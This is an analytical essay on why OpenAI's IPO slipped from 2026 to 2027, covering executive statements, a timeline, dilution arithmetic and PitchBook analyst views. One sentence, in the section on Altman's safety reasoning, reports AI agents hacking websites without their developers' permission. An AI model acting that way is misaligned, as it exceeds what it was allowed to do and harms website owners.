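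On 27 April Altman and Friar jointly called reports of friction between them "ridiculous". Rolfes, the PitchBook analyst, took the denial as a sign that the reports were close to accurate, arguing that healthy companies don't need to deny such things. I don't find this convincing, since two executives who agreed would also deny a false story. The denial was about spending on computing, so it doesn't show whether they disagreed about the IPO date.

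Friar's doubts about revenue had some basis. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* reports that OpenAI had missed several monthly revenue targets and its goal of a billion weekly ChatGPT users. In public she was much more optimistic, saying the company was "going up a vertical wall of demand".

In mid-April Friar told the Financial Times that her job was to create "max flexibility, max optionality", as The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reported. A confidential draft S-1 provides that flexibility. If the reports were right, it let Altman keep his chance of an early listing while Friar prepared for 2027, so they could agree to submit it without agreeing on a date. Rolfes wrote in July that the filing "split the difference" between them.

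### How the date moved

OpenAI has never announced a listing date. The expected one comes from leaks, messages to staff and a few remarks in public.

| Date | Who | Expected listing | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Friar, to associates | 2027 | Unnamed people |
| April 2026 | Altman | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Unnamed people |
| June 2026 | Altman, to staff | Within the next year | Leaked message |
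| 25 June 2026 | OpenAI's leaders | Leaning toward 2027 | Three unnamed people |
| 19 August 2026 | Friar, to staff | 2027, or sooner | Two unnamed people |
| 11 September 2026 | Altman | Not 2026 | Filmed interview |
| 4 November 2026 | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Ready in 2027 | Remark on stage |
| 1 December 2026 | OpenAI | First half of 2027 | Financial Times report |

Altman's forecast in June extended to June 2027, so a listing in the first half of that year would roughly meet it. Only the plan for an autumn listing slipped, and OpenAI had never confirmed that plan.

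Friar made her firmest statement on timing in August, when she told staff that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if it kept growing fast, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*. She called the IPO "another fundraise" and told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first. Dina writes that this put the timing on the record, but CNBC got the remarks from two unnamed people.

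Altman ruled out 2026 on the record three weeks later. Brockman was more cautious than Friar had been. When an interviewer asked him in November whether OpenAI could be ready for an IPO the next year, he said only that he thought so, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI总裁称公司大部分收入来自企业销售，预计2027年做好上市准备* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report.

*OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) presents the move of OpenAI's IPO from 2026 to 2027 as a result of Anthropic's IPO. The dates don't support this, because Altman had ruled out 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began trading.

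### The $1 trillion target

Reuters first reported the $1 trillion figure in October 2025, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI May Target $1 Trillion Valuation in IPO, Reuters Says* (2025) relayed it. OpenAI's valuation was then $500 billion, so an IPO at $1 trillion would have doubled it. By June 2026 its valuation was $852 billion, and $1 trillion was only 17% higher.

According to The New York Times, OpenAI's advisers told its executives in June that the company could wait until 2027 and list at $1 trillion, or list sooner at a lower valuation. Altman answered that any cut to the $1 trillion was unacceptable, Babu wrote for Reuters. The Times cited three people involved in the deliberations, which is decent sourcing for a private conversation, though all three were anonymous.

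Quartz reported that the advisers were worried about the fall in SpaceX's shares after its debut and about swings in technology shares generally. They doubted that ordinary investors would buy OpenAI's shares at the price Altman wanted.

Dina noted in late June that OpenAI had not yet met investors about an IPO, so the advisers were using their own judgement for both prices. They could not promise $1 trillion in 2027. Altman was choosing between a lower price that he could probably have got fairly soon and a higher one that depended on how OpenAI and the stock market did over the following year.

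### What holding out for $1 trillion is worth

The reports do not say how far below $1 trillion the advisers thought OpenAI would have to go. Suppose it could have listed in 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $852 billion, its March valuation, and wanted to raise $60 billion, the minimum it was reportedly discussing in October 2025. The table shows how much of the company it would have to sell at that price and at three others.

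| Pre-money valuation | Stake sold to raise $60 billion | What a holder of 1% has left |
|---|---|---|
| $700 billion | 7.9% | 0.921% |
| $852 billion | 6.6% | 0.934% |
| $1 trillion | 5.7% | 0.943% |
| $1.25 trillion | 4.6% | 0.954% |

If OpenAI goes public at a valuation of $1 trillion rather than $852 billion, its existing shareholders keep about an extra 0.9% of the company, worth roughly $10 billion.

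In return, OpenAI has to do without the $60 billion for a year. Shares it could sell for $100 now would bring in about $117 a year later, so waiting is better if the company would earn less than 17% on the money in the meantime. In a safe investment at 4%, the $60 billion would earn $2.4 billion. If OpenAI had to borrow the same amount at 12% instead, it would pay $7.2 billion in interest. Waiting is better in both cases.

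Waiting would be the worse choice if the money bought computers that earned more than 17% in their first year, which is possible for a company that has to turn customers away. But OpenAI still had more than $100 billion in September, so most of the extra $60 billion would probably have stayed in the bank for that year.

This comparison assumes that OpenAI is certain of a $1 trillion valuation in 2027. If valuations of $1 trillion and $700 billion were equally likely, it would sell an average of 6.8% of itself, slightly more than if it had listed straight away. The chance of $1 trillion would have to be about 60% for waiting to break even, and higher once the cost of the delay is included.

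An early IPO would also have protected OpenAI against a year in which few investors wanted to fund AI. To have six months of spending in reserve at the end of 2027, it needs to raise between $30 billion and $57 billion by then. An IPO that raised $60 billion in the autumn of 2026 would have covered even the higher figure. I think this is a better argument against waiting than the lost interest, because a company that runs short of cash has to take whatever price investors offer.

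Besides the 0.9%, Altman may have cared that listing below $852 billion would have left investors who bought shares in March, and staff who had joined since then, with losses on paper. None of the reports gives this as his reason.

### PitchBook's view in April and July

In his April note, *The IPO That Cannot Afford to Wait*, Rolfes considered a listing in the fourth quarter of 2026 unrealistic. He thought mid- to late 2027 was more likely, because investors would want several more quarters of good results before they trusted OpenAI to pay for its computing contracts. The title refers to the danger that Anthropic would list first and investors would then value OpenAI by comparison with a company that had better finances.

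His July note was called *Waiting for $1 Trillion*. In it, Rolfes treated the delay as evidence that OpenAI's own managers did not think investors would pay $1 trillion yet. He ranked four reasons for the delay:

1. SpaceX's shares had fallen by about a third from their peak, which raised doubts about whether demand for a huge new listing would last.
2. If OpenAI listed in the autumn, investors would compare its losses for 2025 with Anthropic's first operating profit.
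3. OpenAI had recently cut its spending plans from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion, and an S-1 would force it to state its obligations precisely.
4. OpenAI had plenty of cash and a way for staff to sell shares, so nothing forced it to list.

Rolfes went too far when he inferred that investors would value OpenAI at no more than the $852 billion of the March round. The advisers reportedly thought it would be valued at less than $1 trillion, which could just as well mean $950 billion.

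He also set out the case for waiting. By 2027 OpenAI might be earning as much from businesses as from consumers, and its new income from advertising and shopping might be large enough to report separately. He calculated that if investors valued OpenAI at the same multiple of revenue as Anthropic, it would need about $49 billion in annual revenue to be worth $1 trillion. It had about $25 billion at the time, and he thought it might need 12 to 18 months to double that.

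OpenAI's business grew faster than he expected. By the end of September, less than three months after the note, its annualised revenue was about $50 billion. In November Brockman said most of its revenue came from business customers, Kitson reported.

Other parts of the case for waiting have held up less well. Rolfes had warned that AI companies are no better than anyone else at timing the stock market, and AI shares fell sharply in October and November. Listing in 2027 also lets OpenAI show investors its accounts for 2026 instead of 2025, which was supposed to help. But its operating losses in the first and third quarters of 2026 alone totaled $22.8 billion, more than in all of 2025, though its revenue is also much higher.

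Investors now also use Anthropic's share price to value OpenAI, as Rolfes had warned. But the Financial Times wrote in December that it was "too soon to say" OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, according to The News International's *OpenAI’s struggles come to the surface* (2026).

### Did OpenAI wait for its plans or for a better price?

If OpenAI waited because some of its plans were easier to carry out as a private company, the listing date should depend on those plans and hardly change with share prices. If it was holding out for a better price, it would likely delay the IPO when the market weakens and list once investors will pay enough.

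| What happened | If OpenAI waited for its plans | If OpenAI waited for a better price |
|---|---|---|
| It prepared for an IPO in autumn 2026 | Surprising | Expected |
| In June, advisers offered $1 trillion later or less money sooner | Surprising | Expected |
| In September, Altman ruled out 2026 and cited safety | Expected | Surprising |
| In the autumn, it sought private money at more than $1 trillion | Expected | Expected, if it thought an IPO would bring less |
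| In November, Anthropic listed successfully in a weak market | Says little | Surprising if the whole market was the problem, but not if OpenAI's finances were |

The events of June suggest that price was the reason for the delay. OpenAI had reportedly been preparing to list within months, and its advisers offered it a choice about money and dates. Altman had told staff that fast self-improvement in AI might be a reason to stay private, but that argument doesn't appear in the accounts of the advisers' discussion.

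In September Altman gave a different reason, telling Fortune that "given everything happening with safety", it would be an ill-advised moment to go public (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). AI agents had been hacking websites without their developers' permission, and an Anthropic researcher had just publicly resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Altman said OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders".

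This is a serious argument, but the nonprofit Foundation would still appoint OpenAI's board after an IPO, and the same public alarm did not stop Anthropic from listing two months later. Garfinkle, who reported on the interview for Fortune, accepted that the safety fears were valid but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than more immediate concerns.

Events in September also weaken the price explanation. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that investors had recently approached OpenAI about a private round at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, more than Altman had wanted in June. By September, OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. It may therefore still have been holding out for a better price, but if its target rises whenever investors meet it, this explanation fits almost any delay.

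A private offer at a $1.2 trillion valuation doesn't prove that OpenAI could have listed at that price. The talks were at an early stage, and an IPO would probably have needed to raise several times as much money as a private round. In the autumn round, few investors were willing to buy at a $1.25 trillion valuation, even with just $20 billion of shares on offer.

Investors were willing to put more than $100 billion into Anthropic's IPO while AI shares were falling, so the weak market alone can't explain why OpenAI stayed private. They seem to have objected more to OpenAI's losses and the price it was asking.

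OpenAI may also not have been ready. This was one of Friar's reported concerns in April, and in November Brockman was still talking about being ready in 2027. Rolfes dismissed the idea because OpenAI had submitted its draft and hired its banks. But a company can finish a draft S-1 before it can reliably produce quarterly accounts, and the IPO did slip to 2027, the year Friar preferred.

The private money OpenAI raised in the autumn makes it easier to delay its listing a little longer. A person familiar with the September talks told Bloomberg that a new round could let the company wait another one or two quarters. By December, OpenAI had secured $11 billion. That would last about two months in 2027 if the company burns the $63 billion that Rolfes cited from its projections in July, or a little over three months if it burns the $40 billion in its newer forecast.
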